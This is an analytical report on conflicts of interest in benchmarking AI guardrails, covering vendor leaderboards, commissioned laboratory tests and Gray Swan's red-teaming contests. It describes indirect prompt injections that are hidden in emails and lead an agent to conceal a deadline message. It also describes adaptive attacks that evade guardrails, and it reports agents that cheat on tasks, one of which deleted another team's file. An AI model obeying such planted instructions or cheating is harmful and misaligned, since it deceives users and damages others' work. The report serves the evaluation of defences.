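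Competitors' settings matter nearly as much. AWS's detection rate in the NeuralTrust test falls from 74.1% to 44.8% as the required confidence rises from low to high. On a separate test of toxic language, Azure's falls from 84.0% to 3.6%. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* warns against comparing a new method with good ones at poor settings. NeuralTrust deserves credit for publishing the whole range and using its competitors' most sensitive settings for its headline comparison. It is less careful in claiming an 18-point lead over AWS "at matched false-positive rates", because its own product flagged 2.3% of harmless prompts and AWS flagged 0.0%. To match AWS, NeuralTrust would have had to tighten its own threshold until it flagged almost no harmless prompts, which would probably have reduced the lead.

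A guardrail can also score well on a benchmark because its training data included the test prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, with 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard ranked first overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, the IBM model in third place on GuardBench, fell by only 6.5 points, the smallest drop of the ten. Young suggests that some models may have been trained on the public prompts. That is plausible, but many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research questions, so they may simply have been harder.

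*GuardNet* (2026), which presents its authors' own detector, also reports results for a model from the company ProtectAI. That model had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on a collection called JBB-Behaviors. The authors interpret this as memorization. However, ProtectAI built the model to detect prompt injection, whereas JBB-Behaviors consists of harmful and harmless requests. A plain harmful request contains no injection, so an injection detector could score zero there. The result may therefore reflect the choice of test more than memorization, and the authors who chose the test had a competing product to present.

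Most of these comparisons also use a fixed list of attacks. Defenses with strong self-reported results have done much worse against attackers who adapt. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) found that most of the 15 guardrail models it tested could be evaded.

Finally, a benchmark's author decides which runs to publish. GuardionAI's leaderboard lists Lakera, ProtectAI, Meta and Alibaba in places five to eight, below AWS, with no scores. On the page for its software, GuardionAI reports an F1 of 86.0% for Lakera and 60.1% for ProtectAI on a test for finance and online shopping, where its own model scored highest at 97.2%. Those results come from a different test, so there may be a good reason for leaving them off the leaderboard. But a buyer who saw only the leaderboard could easily conclude that Lakera had finished behind AWS, which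 scored 10.8%.

### Mindgard, a critic that sells tests

*The Guardrail Credibility Gap*, an article by Mindgard, a company that came out of research at Lancaster University, criticizes guardrail makers who claim to detect 95% to 98% of attacks or more. Mindgard argues that public test sets are full of obvious attacks, and that sellers know the major benchmarks well enough to do well on them even without training on them. It adds that customers who try to test a product themselves often lack the skill, so they ask the seller how to do it and end up using the seller's methods. Mindgard calls the result "marking your own homework" and compares it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

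The argument about customers is convincing, and it fits the bank's position. The Volkswagen comparison goes too far, because Volkswagen installed software that recognized an official test and changed how the engine ran, and Mindgard offers no evidence that a guardrail maker has done anything similar. Its evidence for the gap comes from its own customers, without names or figures. Mindgard also reports that it has yet to find a guardrail it could not bypass. That may well be true, but a guardrail that someone can bypass after long effort may still stop most attacks, so the claim does not contradict a high detection rate.

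Mindgard has a commercial interest in the doubts it raises about guardrails. On 1 June 2026 it launched GuardBuster, a product that tests guardrails with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defense. In *Mindgard launches GuardBuster to test AI guardrails* (Salivio, 2026), the company's chief product officer says the industry needs "independent validation" and offers GuardBuster as a way to get it. Eleven days later, Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* (2026) gave buyers five questions to ask, including whether the guardrail has faced adaptive attacks, whether anyone independent has validated it, and how testing will continue after launch. These are sensible questions, but a customer who takes them seriously is likely to need something like GuardBuster. The article does say that benchmarks are not useless.

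A tester like Mindgard benefits from finding failures, which is the opposite of a guardrail maker's incentive. But if Mindgard shows a bank an attack that got through, the bank can replay it the same day. The bank can therefore reasonably trust a specific failure Mindgard reports more than the company's general remarks about the market.

### Why vendors' data are still useful

Guardrail makers often know more about attacks than anyone else who is willing to publish. Lakera runs an online game called Gandalf, in which people try to trick an AI into revealing a secret. The documentation page *Lakera Guard* reports that the game has collected over 80 million prompts from more than a million players, and that Lakera has released 279,000 of them. Few academic groups could collect a similar dataset. Vendors also test the commercial products that GuardBench leaves out, and they can do so within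 weeks of a new kind of attack appearing.

Lakera used some of the game's attacks in its own benchmark, PINT, which contains 3,007 inputs in English. It keeps the inputs private so that nobody can train on them, and promises never to train its own product on them directly. Lakera (2024) reported that Lakera Guard came first with 98.1%, followed by AWS with 92.8%. Azure scored 84.3% in a test run ten months before the AWS test. Even if Lakera keeps its promise, its product could still have an advantage, because Lakera trains it on attacks from the same game.

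Guardrails AI, another seller, says in *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* that it has released both its data and its code. Anyone can then repeat the comparison, change a competitor's settings or remove a group of attacks. But the test will lose value as other companies train on it, which Lakera wants to avoid. Lakera has released its code and lets people apply for access to the data, a reasonable compromise if it also approves competitors. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* recommends letting the makers of each product set it up themselves and reporting who declined, which would be easy for vendors.

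Vendors' figures are also more believable when they are unflattering. NeuralTrust reports that its detector catches 99.8% of hidden instructions overall but only 81.1% of those in web pages that an AI agent reads in a browser. It had no commercial reason to invent the lower number. Vendors' favorable results for a competitor deserve some trust for the same reason. Li and colleagues measured Lakera Guard at 95.3%. Waibl and colleagues, who had nothing to sell, found a very close 95.6% for prompt injection, although the two tests used different attacks.

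Benchmarks published by outside firms can still have ties to sellers. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, for instance, was made "in partnership with NVIDIA", whose models were among those compared. Vendors also sponsor or commission laboratory tests.

The bank does have test data that no vendor can match, its customers' ordinary messages. It could run 10,000 of them through each guardrail, with suitable privacy protection, and count the alerts. Nobody at the bank would need to know how to write an attack. If attacks are as rare as one in 1,000, nearly all the alerts will be false. At the rates in GuardionAI's table, ModernGuard would flag about 1,600 of the messages and AWS about 30.

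## Laboratory tests of guardrails that vendors sponsor or commission

An outside laboratory does not sell guardrails, so it can fix some of the problems with vendors' own benchmarks. But its customers are often the companies whose products it tests. Vendors can influence these tests by paying for them, helping to write the method, withdrawing a bad result or buying the right to advertise a good one. A laboratory can refuse one kind of influence and still depend on another.

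### The antivirus industry's version of the dispute

Antivirus makers faced the same disputes earlier. In 2017 Ars Technica reported that the antivirus maker Cylance had given a prospective customer 48 files for comparing its product with others. Cylance's product flagged all 48, while its competitors flagged most of them. The customer's engineer found that seven of the files were not malware, so products that didn't flag those seven were right, and Cylance's perfect score included seven false positives.

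In 2018 the laboratory NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, under US antitrust law. It alleged that the vendors had used AMTSO's new standard to shut out laboratories that did not follow it. No court found that they had, but the tested companies helped write the rules for testers. AMTSO had begun work on the standard before the lawsuit, and Jacob (2017), in *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*, linked that work to "several recent controversies in published tests".

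AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) covers tests intended for publication. Laboratories now cite a slightly later version, but the 2019 text requires a laboratory to notify every vendor it may include at least five business days before the test starts. The final report must disclose who funded the test, any material conflicts of interest, and which other services tested vendors could have bought from the laboratory. It must also disclose whether the company that ordered the test chose the attacks.

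A vendor can become a "participant" at no extra charge if it discloses its own conflicts of interest and any product feature that interferes with testing. A participant may check how the laboratory set up its product and comment on the results. AMTSO will publish the comments with one reply from the laboratory. A vendor can ask to stay out of a test, but the laboratory may refuse unless its own test plan offers an opt-out.

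These rules make a test easier to judge, but AMTSO states that they do not guarantee accurate results. They also let a laboratory charge vendors to enter a test or dispute a score. AMTSO does not confirm private tests, meaning those that nobody intends to publish. It is unclear whether a test counts as private when the vendor that ordered it waits for the score before deciding whether to publish.

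Ten of the fifteen members of the 2019 working group came from security vendors, including CrowdStrike and Symantec, and two came from testing laboratories. Staff from Cylance and NSS Labs had worked on earlier versions. Vend
 staff also helped write AMTSO's June 2026 draft on agentic products.

### Who paid for F5's 98.36%

F5 (2026), which sells application security, announced in March that SecureIQLab had given its AI Guardrails product a security score of 98.36%. The guardrail blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks in ten categories. F5 presented the evaluation as independent third-party testing.

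F5 says on the report's download page that it "engaged" SecureIQLab and had no part in designing or running the test. The page does not mention a fee, but F5 very likely paid one. According to SecureIQLab's *The Services We Offer*, comparative tests are free to vendors and their data are public. The laboratory charges for development testing, which produces no published report, and for "strategic validation", which produces a published report but keeps the data confidential. F5's test covered a single product and produced a report, so it looks like strategic validation.

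Public descriptions of the test obscure F5's role in commissioning it. In the week of F5's announcement, SecureIQLab said on its conference page that its tests are "non-commissioned and funded entirely by SecureIQLab". It describes its comparative tests this way, but the description does not fit a test that F5 ordered. The reseller Carahsoft lists F5's *AI Guardrails Security Efficacy Validation Report* as the product of "independent testing" and does not mention that F5 engaged the laboratory. A bank's purchasing team that found the report there could easily mistake it for a third-party test with no ties to the seller.

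If F5 stayed out of the test design, as it states, that matters because the choice of attacks can change a score considerably. But F5 still chose the laboratory and which results to advertise. Its two web pages give scores for six of the ten categories. Five are above the overall score, from 98.68% for "excessive agency" (an AI agent doing more than it should) to 99.72% for toxic output. The sixth, unsafe outputs, is 95.7% and appears only on the download page. It must have pulled down the overall score, perhaps along with some of the four categories that F5 lists on neither page.

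Neither page gives a false positive rate for the guardrail, and the 98.36% figure is based only on attacks. The full report may include a false positive rate, but F5's advertising does not.

### One guardrail with two scores for prompt injection

F5 announced a second SecureIQLab test in the same post. The laboratory sent roughly 2,000 attacks and harmless requests to F5's web firewall, a filter for ordinary website traffic, with and without the guardrail. Adding the guardrail raised the share of AI attacks stopped from 19% to 97%. The combined products stopped 95% of prompt injections, while the guardrail had stopped 99.33% in the first test, so the miss rate was more than seven times as high (5% against 0.67%).

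F5 reports a false positive result from this second test, but only for the web firewall, which correctly let through 93.4% of harmless requests.

Luck could explain the gap between the two scores only if the second test contained very few prompt injections, and F5 doesn't say how many there were. If there were 20, one miss would give a score of 95%, and a guardrail that truly misses 0.67% of attacks would miss at least one in about an eighth of such tests. If there were 100, a score of 95% or lower would require at least five misses, which would happen in fewer than one in 1,000 tests.

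A different mix of attacks is a more likely cause. On the download page, F5 describes the 99.3% as the score for *direct* prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instruction. The 95% is for LLM01, a category in the AI risk list published by the security non-profit OWASP. That category also includes indirect attacks, which hide instructions in documents or web pages. If the guardrail caught 99.33% of direct attacks and 80% of indirect ones, it would score about 95% on a test in which 22% of the attacks were indirect. The bank's report in the earlier hypothetical example had the same weakness.

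How testers generate attacks can have a similar effect. If a script rewords one attack 100 times, a guardrail that recognizes the pattern gets 100 successes for detecting what is essentially the same attack. A large test may therefore contain far fewer distinct attacks than its size suggests. The set-up also differed, because the second test ran with ordinary business traffic in the background and may have used other settings.

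Both scores could be correct, but they imply very different risks for the bank. Suppose a fraudster makes 100 attempts, each with the same independent chance of success. The chance that at least one gets through is about 49% at a miss rate of 0.67% and over 99% at a miss rate of 5%. Real fraudsters learn from failed attempts, so their odds are probably better.

F5 deserves some credit for publishing both scores, though it listed the 99.33% among its "strongest results" and put the 95% in a chart caption.

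### Sellers who help to write the method

Five days before F5's announcement, NSS Labs published two papers on how companies should evaluate AI security. (The laboratory closed in 2020 and has since returned under the same name.) NSS Labs (2026) says it developed the papers with AWS, F5 and Microsoft, "as well as other industry leaders". All three companies sell guardrails.

F5's *Setting the standard* (2026), a post by one of its marketing directors, describes the second paper as a guide for buyers, with questions to ask vendors, warning signs and numerical criteria. F5's press release on Business Wire calls the work a "blueprint" for independent testing. F5 argues that companies like it see attacks and failures that most others never encounter. That is true, and a laboratory that ignored what they see would probably write a worse test.

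Sellers may define the problem as one that their products solve. F5 describes guardrails as controls that "operate outside the model", and says that the first paper treats AI security as more than a "model-only problem". Both positions are defensible, since even a well-trained model can be fooled. But a buyer who starts from them will look for a product to add, and may overlook cheaper options such as the general-purpose model that Bassani and Sanchez tried.

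On 23 March, NSS Labs announced its own program for testing guardrails in seven areas. Five closely match themes in F5's summary of the first paper: malicious inputs, dangerous outputs, resilience, AI agents, and record-keeping. The other two are the accuracy of policy enforcement and the effect on performance. Companies whose products NSS Labs may test had helped with the framework before the lab finished its test method. The overlap with the paper doesn't prove that vendors steered the test, because any competent tester would cover most of these areas.

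Vendors would have more room to influence the result through the weight given to each area than through the choice of areas. Suppose guardrail A blocks 90% of attacks and scores 100% for record-keeping, while guardrail B blocks 97% and scores 60%. If the two areas count equally, A wins by 95 to 78.5. If blocking counts for 90% of the total, B wins by 93.3 to 91. A large platform company with excellent record-keeping could sincerely argue for equal weights.

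NSS Labs invited security vendors and their corporate customers to comment on a draft of its test method before publishing it in April. Readers could judge the vendors' influence much better if NSS Labs published those comments and the changes it made. Its lead partner, Keysight, makes testing equipment and is helping develop and run the program. The announcement doesn't say whether Keysight is also funding it. Keysight seems to have more to gain from additional testing, preferably with its tools, than from any particular guardrail doing well. That is a milder conflict than F5's, although guardrail makers may also be Keysight's customers.

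NSS Labs, too, has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with vendors. In *Testing for Security Vendors*, it offers them tests that can "support marketing claims with credible data".

### A comparison that the laboratory funds itself

SecureIQLab offers its comparative test as an alternative, with "criteria no vendor designed". Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) calls it a "non-commissioned, independently funded test" and lists 18 products under consideration. The list includes products from F5, Google and Lakera but none from AWS or Microsoft, so the test may not help a bank that already uses an AWS or Microsoft product.

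The test design addresses some of the omissions in F5's advertising. Of the test's 32 scenarios, 24 are attacks and eight are harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a security trainer explaining prompt injection or an order number that resembles a credit card number. The laboratory runs every product at its vendor's recommended default settings and discloses any exceptions. That prevents the tester from favoring a product through its settings, although a vendor that knows about the test could still choose its defaults to raise its score.

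The score combines blocking and logging, so it is not a detection rate. A product gets full credit for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without a useful log, and 25% for logging it but letting it through. A guardrail that blocks every attack but fails to log a fifth of them would score 95% (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75). So would one that blocks and logs 95% of attacks and misses the rest completely. The bank would much prefer the first guardrail, but it could not tell from a single security score which one it was buying.

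Even when the laboratory funds a test itself, its earlier dealings with vendors can also create a conflict. SecureIQLab declares no known conflicts "related to the selection of vendors", which is narrower than having no conflicts. It published the plan in the same month that F5 advertised the test it had commissioned from the laboratory. F5 says that SecureIQLab's evaluations help it to "continually refine" its products. If the two tests share attacks or methods, F5 may in effect have paid to practice for the free comparison. Under AMTSO's 2019 standard, a vendor's earlier exposure to the test material is relevant to fairness, so the final report should mention any overlap.

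SecureIQLab promises in the plan's attestations to treat all products equally and to disclose its funding and any material conflicts. The attestations page is labeled TP158, the number of the laboratory's earlier cloud firewall test, instead of TP193, the number AMTSO gave this test. This is probably a copying error, but it is unfortunate because the laboratory vouches for its compliance on that page.

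David Ellis signed the attestations for SecureIQLab. In 2025 AMTSO listed a David Ellis, apparently the same person, as its chief financial officer and a member of its board, alongside staff of other laboratories and of vendors. AMTSO's members, mainly security vendors and laboratories, elect the board. Such overlap is common in a small industry, and nobody has hidden it. But it makes AMTSO's confirmation that a SecureIQLab test follows AMTSO's standard closer to a check by colleagues than to one by a regulator.

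The most useful result for buyers would be F5's score in this comparison, alongside the 98.36% from the test F5 ordered. The official listing, AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gave 20 July 2026 as the publication date, and SecureIQLab was aiming for Black Hat, a security conference that summer. It is unclear whether the results appeared.

### Disputing and withdrawing a bad score

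Vendors in the SecureIQLab comparison see their preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them. They must provide evidence, and the laboratory makes the final decision. It may retest a product that it set up wrongly, and it applies any change in scoring to every vendor. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it mostly catches those that lower a vendor's score. Suppose the laboratory wrongly records ten attacks out of 1,000 as missed and ten others as blocked, so the errors cancel out. The vendor will look for the ten false misses and has no reason to report the ten false blocks, so a successful dispute leaves its score one percentage point too high. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to recheck a sample of the attacks it recorded as blocked as carefully as it rechecks disputed misses.

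A vendor that loses its dispute may want its product left out of the report. SecureIQLab considers such requests on only three grounds: the product is outside the test's scope, it is not generally available, or the laboratory decides that publication "would not serve the public interest". A low score is not a ground, but vendors can apply until the dispute period ends, after they have seen their scores, and the plan doesn't define the public interest. If the laboratory agrees at that stage, it lists the product as "Tested, not published". That label is a useful safeguard because a bank can ask the vendor what happened, and a vendor with an excellent score would seldom have wanted to withdraw.

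SE Labs, a British laboratory, is stricter about comparisons. Its *Public and private testing* explains that vendors must decide before a comparative test starts whether to publish the results, because only one vendor can come first. SE Labs also refuses to publish a comparison that one of the competitors has sponsored, partly because readers would wonder how many unpublished tests came before the "right" result.

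For reports on a single product, SE Labs lets the paying vendor decide whether to publish after seeing the score. The vendor "can celebrate by publishing the report" if the product does well, or use the data to improve it if not. F5's test also covered a single product, although SecureIQLab's price table doesn't show when its clients must decide. Letting vendors choose can have a large effect on the market even if every test is honest. Suppose ten vendors order tests and score 81%, 83%, 85% and so on up to 99%, for an average of 90%. If only the three that scored above 94% publish, buyers see an average of 97% and may conclude that guardrails in general are that good.

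Buyers can infer little from a missing report under this system. SE Labs points out that it may be testing the vendor privately, or that the vendor may avoid testing altogether.

### Buying the right to advertise

SecureIQLab doesn't charge vendors for its comparison, but under the test plan they must buy the rights before using the results in marketing. After its 2026 comparison of 12 cloud firewalls, SecureIQLab invited vendors to ask about "reprint packages" and licenses for its badges. It tells them on its services page that its work has brought a "tenfold increase in their overall brand value".

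Vendors have little use for a license to advertise a poor score, so a laboratory's income from these licenses depends on good scores. If 12 of 18 products do well instead of three, the laboratory has 12 likely customers instead of three. This can matter even if the laboratory has promised vendors nothing, because when it chooses between two reasonable pass marks, it knows the lower one will sell more licenses.

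Leniency benefits a lab only up to a point, because a badge is worth less to each vendor when every competitor has it. The cloud firewall results also suggest that SecureIQLab will publish unflattering scores, since it announced a gap of 62 percentage points among the 12 vendors. Any bias is therefore more likely to appear as generous scoring near the pass mark than as praise for very poor products.

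Laboratories also endorse products in vendors' advertising. When F5 announced that SecureIQLab had rated it a "Leader" in a 2024 test of web protection, the press release quoted Ellis calling F5's product "markedly superior to the group average". The statement may well have been accurate. But two years later Ellis signed the plan for a comparison in which F5 might compete against 17 other products, and some of their makers had never received such an endorsement.

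The arrangements differ in which kinds of influence they allow:

| Influence | F5's guardrail test | SecureIQLab's comparison | SE Labs' comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying for the test | Very probably | No | Indirectly, since vendors buy consultancy that funds the tests |
| Shaping the method | None, according to F5 | Feedback on settings, disputes over results | Review of results for errors |
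| Withdrawing a result | Terms not public | On three grounds, even after seeing the score | Only before the test |
| Buying the right to advertise | Terms not public | Yes | Yes, through licenses to redistribute reports |

A vendor's freedom to suppress a result may do more harm than payment alone, though payment gets most of the attention. A vendor that pays for a test still risks embarrassment if it leaves the attacks to the laboratory and commits in advance to publishing, while one that pays nothing avoids that risk if it can withdraw after seeing its score. F5 could easily have made its 98.36% result more convincing by stating that it had promised before the test began to publish the result, and by disclosing whether it had ordered any other tests.

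## Gray Swan: attack testing and a guardrail from one company

Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, sells both guardrails and attack testing. It stands to benefit from good test scores when selling guardrails and from bad ones when selling attack testing. It also tests new models for their developers, some of which publish the results as evidence of safety.

### Three products that share their attacks

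Gray Swan's Arena is a website where people compete for prizes by attacking AI models. The company also makes Shade, software that automatically attacks a customer's AI system and adapts as it goes, and Cygnal, a guardrail. According to LiteLLM's software manual *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, Cygnal scores a conversation from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to break the customer's rules, and the customer's software can then block the conversation or just monitor it.

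Gray Swan trains Cygnal on attacks from the Arena's contests and builds new ones into Shade. Gray Swan's *Close the AI Attack Surface* promises that "every vulnerability Shade finds becomes a defense Cygnal enforces".

Gray Swan puts the Arena's community at 15,000 people on some pages and 23,000 on others. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports about 15,000, measured by participation in a chat channel. Only 464 people took part in the contest behind the study described below.

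Gray Swan also offers model makers "weight-level safety training", which changes a model's weights so that its safety training is harder to undo. The company could therefore train a model, test it and then sell a guardrail for it.

Gray Swan uses its attack testing to advertise its guardrail, Cygnal. *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats*, the product's sales page, claims the "lowest bypass rate in the industry" and mentions that developers cite the company in their safety documents. But being cited for attack testing is not evidence that Cygnal works well. On its home page, Gray Swan also claims the highest block rate and the lowest false positive rate on the market, without giving a figure for either.

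### How AI developers use the results

Developers often describe a new model's abilities and risks in a system card, also called a model card. Gray Swan offers them "findings rigorous enough to cite in your model card".

Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests for its model Claude Mythos Preview. *gray swan*, a page of notes on the evaluation, describes tests in which Shade had up to 200 attempts to refine an attack on the model as it wrote code. In another test, with 19 scenarios, Mythos Preview had the lowest attack success rates of the models compared. Gray Swan and Anthropic found grading mistakes in that test, and the published figures use the corrected grades. If Anthropic mainly checked the failures counted against its own model, the corrections would tend to favor it, as in vendors' disputes with SecureIQLab, but not if the two companies rechecked every model's results.

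Reflection AI, another developer, presents results from Gray Swan's contests in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It discloses there that it is co-sponsoring another contest, in which people attack its model Beam. Kahn reports that this contest offers $300,000 in prizes and that the other sponsors are Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Sponsoring a contest creates a weaker conflict of interest than paying for a report, because the prizes reward people who break the models. But Gray Swan still relies on companies it ranks for the prize money that attracts its attackers.

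Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted testers sign nondisclosure agreements. Outsiders see those results only if someone releases them.

A bank's compliance file could include Gray Swan's work three times. The bank's assistant might run on a model whose system card cites Gray Swan, use Cygnal as its guardrail, and come with a test report from Shade. An auditor could easily count these as three separate pieces of evidence.

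### A contest with government partners

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-documented result, which comes from a contest with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the contest. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US government institutes.

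Contestants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios by hiding instructions in material an AI agent would read. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it caused the harmful action and kept any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. A program checked the action in 39 of the 41 scenarios, usually with a second judge that scored the answer.

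Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants saw the models under random names, which made it hard to go easy on a sponsor's model. However, they could choose which models to attack, and a model that drew the best attackers would look weaker. The settings also differed, with step-by-step reasoning turned off for most models but on for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others.

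The success rate also depends on the denominator. Contestants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. A guardrail seller would prefer the larger number because it makes unprotected models look more dangerous. Dziemian and colleagues used the smaller one, which is also fairer because contestants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit.

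They describe their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because contestants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A fraudster attacking a bank would usually know less. But the bound applies only to a single turn, and a real attacker may be able to try again after seeing how the assistant responds.

### The public tracker and OpenAI's board

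On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, run them on new models and promise to publish every result. That promise addresses a serious problem with commissioned tests, where a developer can hide a bad score by declining to publish it. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to stop developers from training on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

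*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, followed by three more OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between Gemini and the other two, but the order near the top is less certain. The results also depend on what Gray Swan counts as cheating. In one example, an agent deleted a file that another team was using to free up storage space, which some people would call careless rather than cheating.

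OpenAI's success is awkward for Zico Kolter, a founder of Gray Swan and its chief scientist. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* identifies him as a member of OpenAI's board. Board members are supposed to look after the company's interests, which obviously include good safety scores. Kolter could reduce the conflict at OpenAI by staying out of decisions about Gray Swan, but that would not settle the conflict at Gray Swan. Any recusal evidently did not keep him from being a senior author of the study by Dziemian and colleagues, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

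None of this shows that OpenAI got better scores than it deserved. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, so OpenAI and Anthropic do not dominate every test. Gray Swan also says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Readers could judge the scores more easily if Gray Swan stated Kolter's role beside OpenAI's results and marked which developers are paying clients.

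### Which way the interests pull

Gray Swan's businesses benefit from different results:

| Gray Swan's business | Result that helps it | A choice that could favor that result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selling Cygnal to companies that use AI | Unprotected models look weak | Reporting the chance of a break after many attempts |
| Testing models for their makers | Clients' models look strong | Giving clients the benefit of the doubt in grading |
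| Testing systems that Cygnal protects | Cygnal looks strong | Using attacks similar to those Cygnal trained on |

The first choice can change a figure greatly. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break and 11.4% against the easiest, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts succeeded independently, the chance of at least one break in 15 attempts would be 4% for the hardest model and 84% for the easiest. Reporting either the rate per attempt or the rate over a series is honest. The series is arguably more realistic, because attackers rarely stop after one failure, but its higher figures also make a stronger case for buying a guardrail.

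The third row involves self-review. Suppose that attackers use 100 techniques equally often and the Arena has discovered 70 of them. Suppose also that Cygnal blocks 95% of attacks that use those 70 techniques, but only half of attacks that use the other 30. If Shade uses only the 70 known techniques, it will report that Cygnal blocks 95% of attacks, although the true rate is 81.5% (0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50). Shade also invents attacks, so the real gap between the reported and true rates may be smaller. A tester with a different collection of attacks would be more likely to find the gap.

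Something similar may already be happening on the tracker. Faisal reports that attackers given 15 attempts broke Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases. On 2 December, Gray Swan added a second result for the model, labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists Cygnet among the company's products, so the new entry probably measures the model with Gray Swan's own protection added. If the second score is much better, the two entries will serve as a before-and-after advertisement. The scores may be accurate, but Gray Swan wrote the test, keeps its items private and apparently made the product it tested.

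The interest in harsh tests and the interest in lenient ones may not cancel out, because they can affect different parts of the result. Guardrail sales depend on whether models in general look vulnerable, while a client cares more about beating its competitors. Suppose 4% of realistic attacks succeed against each of two models, and only the first model's maker is a client. Harsher attacks raise both rates to 8%, and generous grading then lowers the client's rate to 6%. Both models now seem to need a guardrail, and the client's model looks safer than the other even though the two are equally vulnerable.

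Two opposing interests cancel out only if they bias the same number equally, and outsiders can't measure whether they do. The interests may also affect different reports. If one report is 10 points too harsh and another is 10 points too lenient, their average is right, but a bank that relies on either report is misled.

Gray Swan's advertising for its guardrail, Cygnal, relies on the trust of leading AI developers. If the company fell out with them, it could lose guardrail sales as well as testing contracts.

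A stronger reason to doubt that Gray Swan favors its clients is that it can't rank them all first. Its home page displays the logos of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic. Google's models came last in both the 2026 study and the cheating test, although Google sponsors Gray Swan's contests. Nvidia's model did very badly on prompt injection, even though the company is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks. Any favoritism would have to be subtle, such as in close results between two leading models.

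### The case for combining attack and defense

People learn to build better guardrails by breaking them, and knowing how guardrails are built helps them choose where to attack. Separating the two jobs would also be expensive. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes, and its chief executive told Kahn that fewer people can now do this work because attacks require more technical skill. Two separate companies might have to compete for the same few experts. Independence rules for laboratories differ on whether one company may do both jobs, but Gray Swan's customers benefit from having both done together.

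Government partners had some outside involvement in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied. CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards and testing, helped with the methods for analyzing the contest and receives data from it, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The UK institute helped design the scenarios, and Dziemian and colleagues promise both institutes the full dataset. Neither institute sells a guardrail, and both could find errors in the analysis. But their work concerned the models, so it does not support Gray Swan's claims about Cygnal. The UK institute's logo nevertheless appears under "Trusted by" on the home page that advertises Cygnal.

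Outsiders can check part of the study. Dziemian and colleagues released the software for running the scenarios, and anyone can use it to try new attacks on any model. They withheld most of the attacks that worked, which is reasonable because criminals could use them. The 95 attacks they released had succeeded against Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but not against any closed model. CAISI reports that attacks developed against strong models often work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. Running the 95 attacks against Claude will therefore tell a researcher little about whether its 0.5% figure was right.

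Developers receive the successful attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, which helps them fix real weaknesses. It may also help them do better in the next contest than companies that did not take part, although Gray Swan plans to write new scenarios each time.

As with Mindgard, a bank can rely most safely on specific attacks that it can replay. If Shade finds nothing once Cygnal is in place, the bank has much less evidence it can check, and should ask a tester that doesn't sell guardrails to attack the system.

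### Security companies that sell both

Such testers may become harder to find, because large security companies now offer attack testing and guardrails together. Sacra's *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security*, an analysis for investors, reports that Cisco includes both in its AI Defense product. SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, whose tools monitor how employees and AI agents use AI and data, and now sells those tools through its existing security platform.

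An independent testing company can profit from finding weaknesses in any guardrail. Once a guardrail maker buys it, a weakness in the new owner's product costs the group money, while a weakness in a competitor's product may bring in customers. Its engineers may still do excellent work, but their reports on the owner's product and on competitors' products no longer deserve equal trust.

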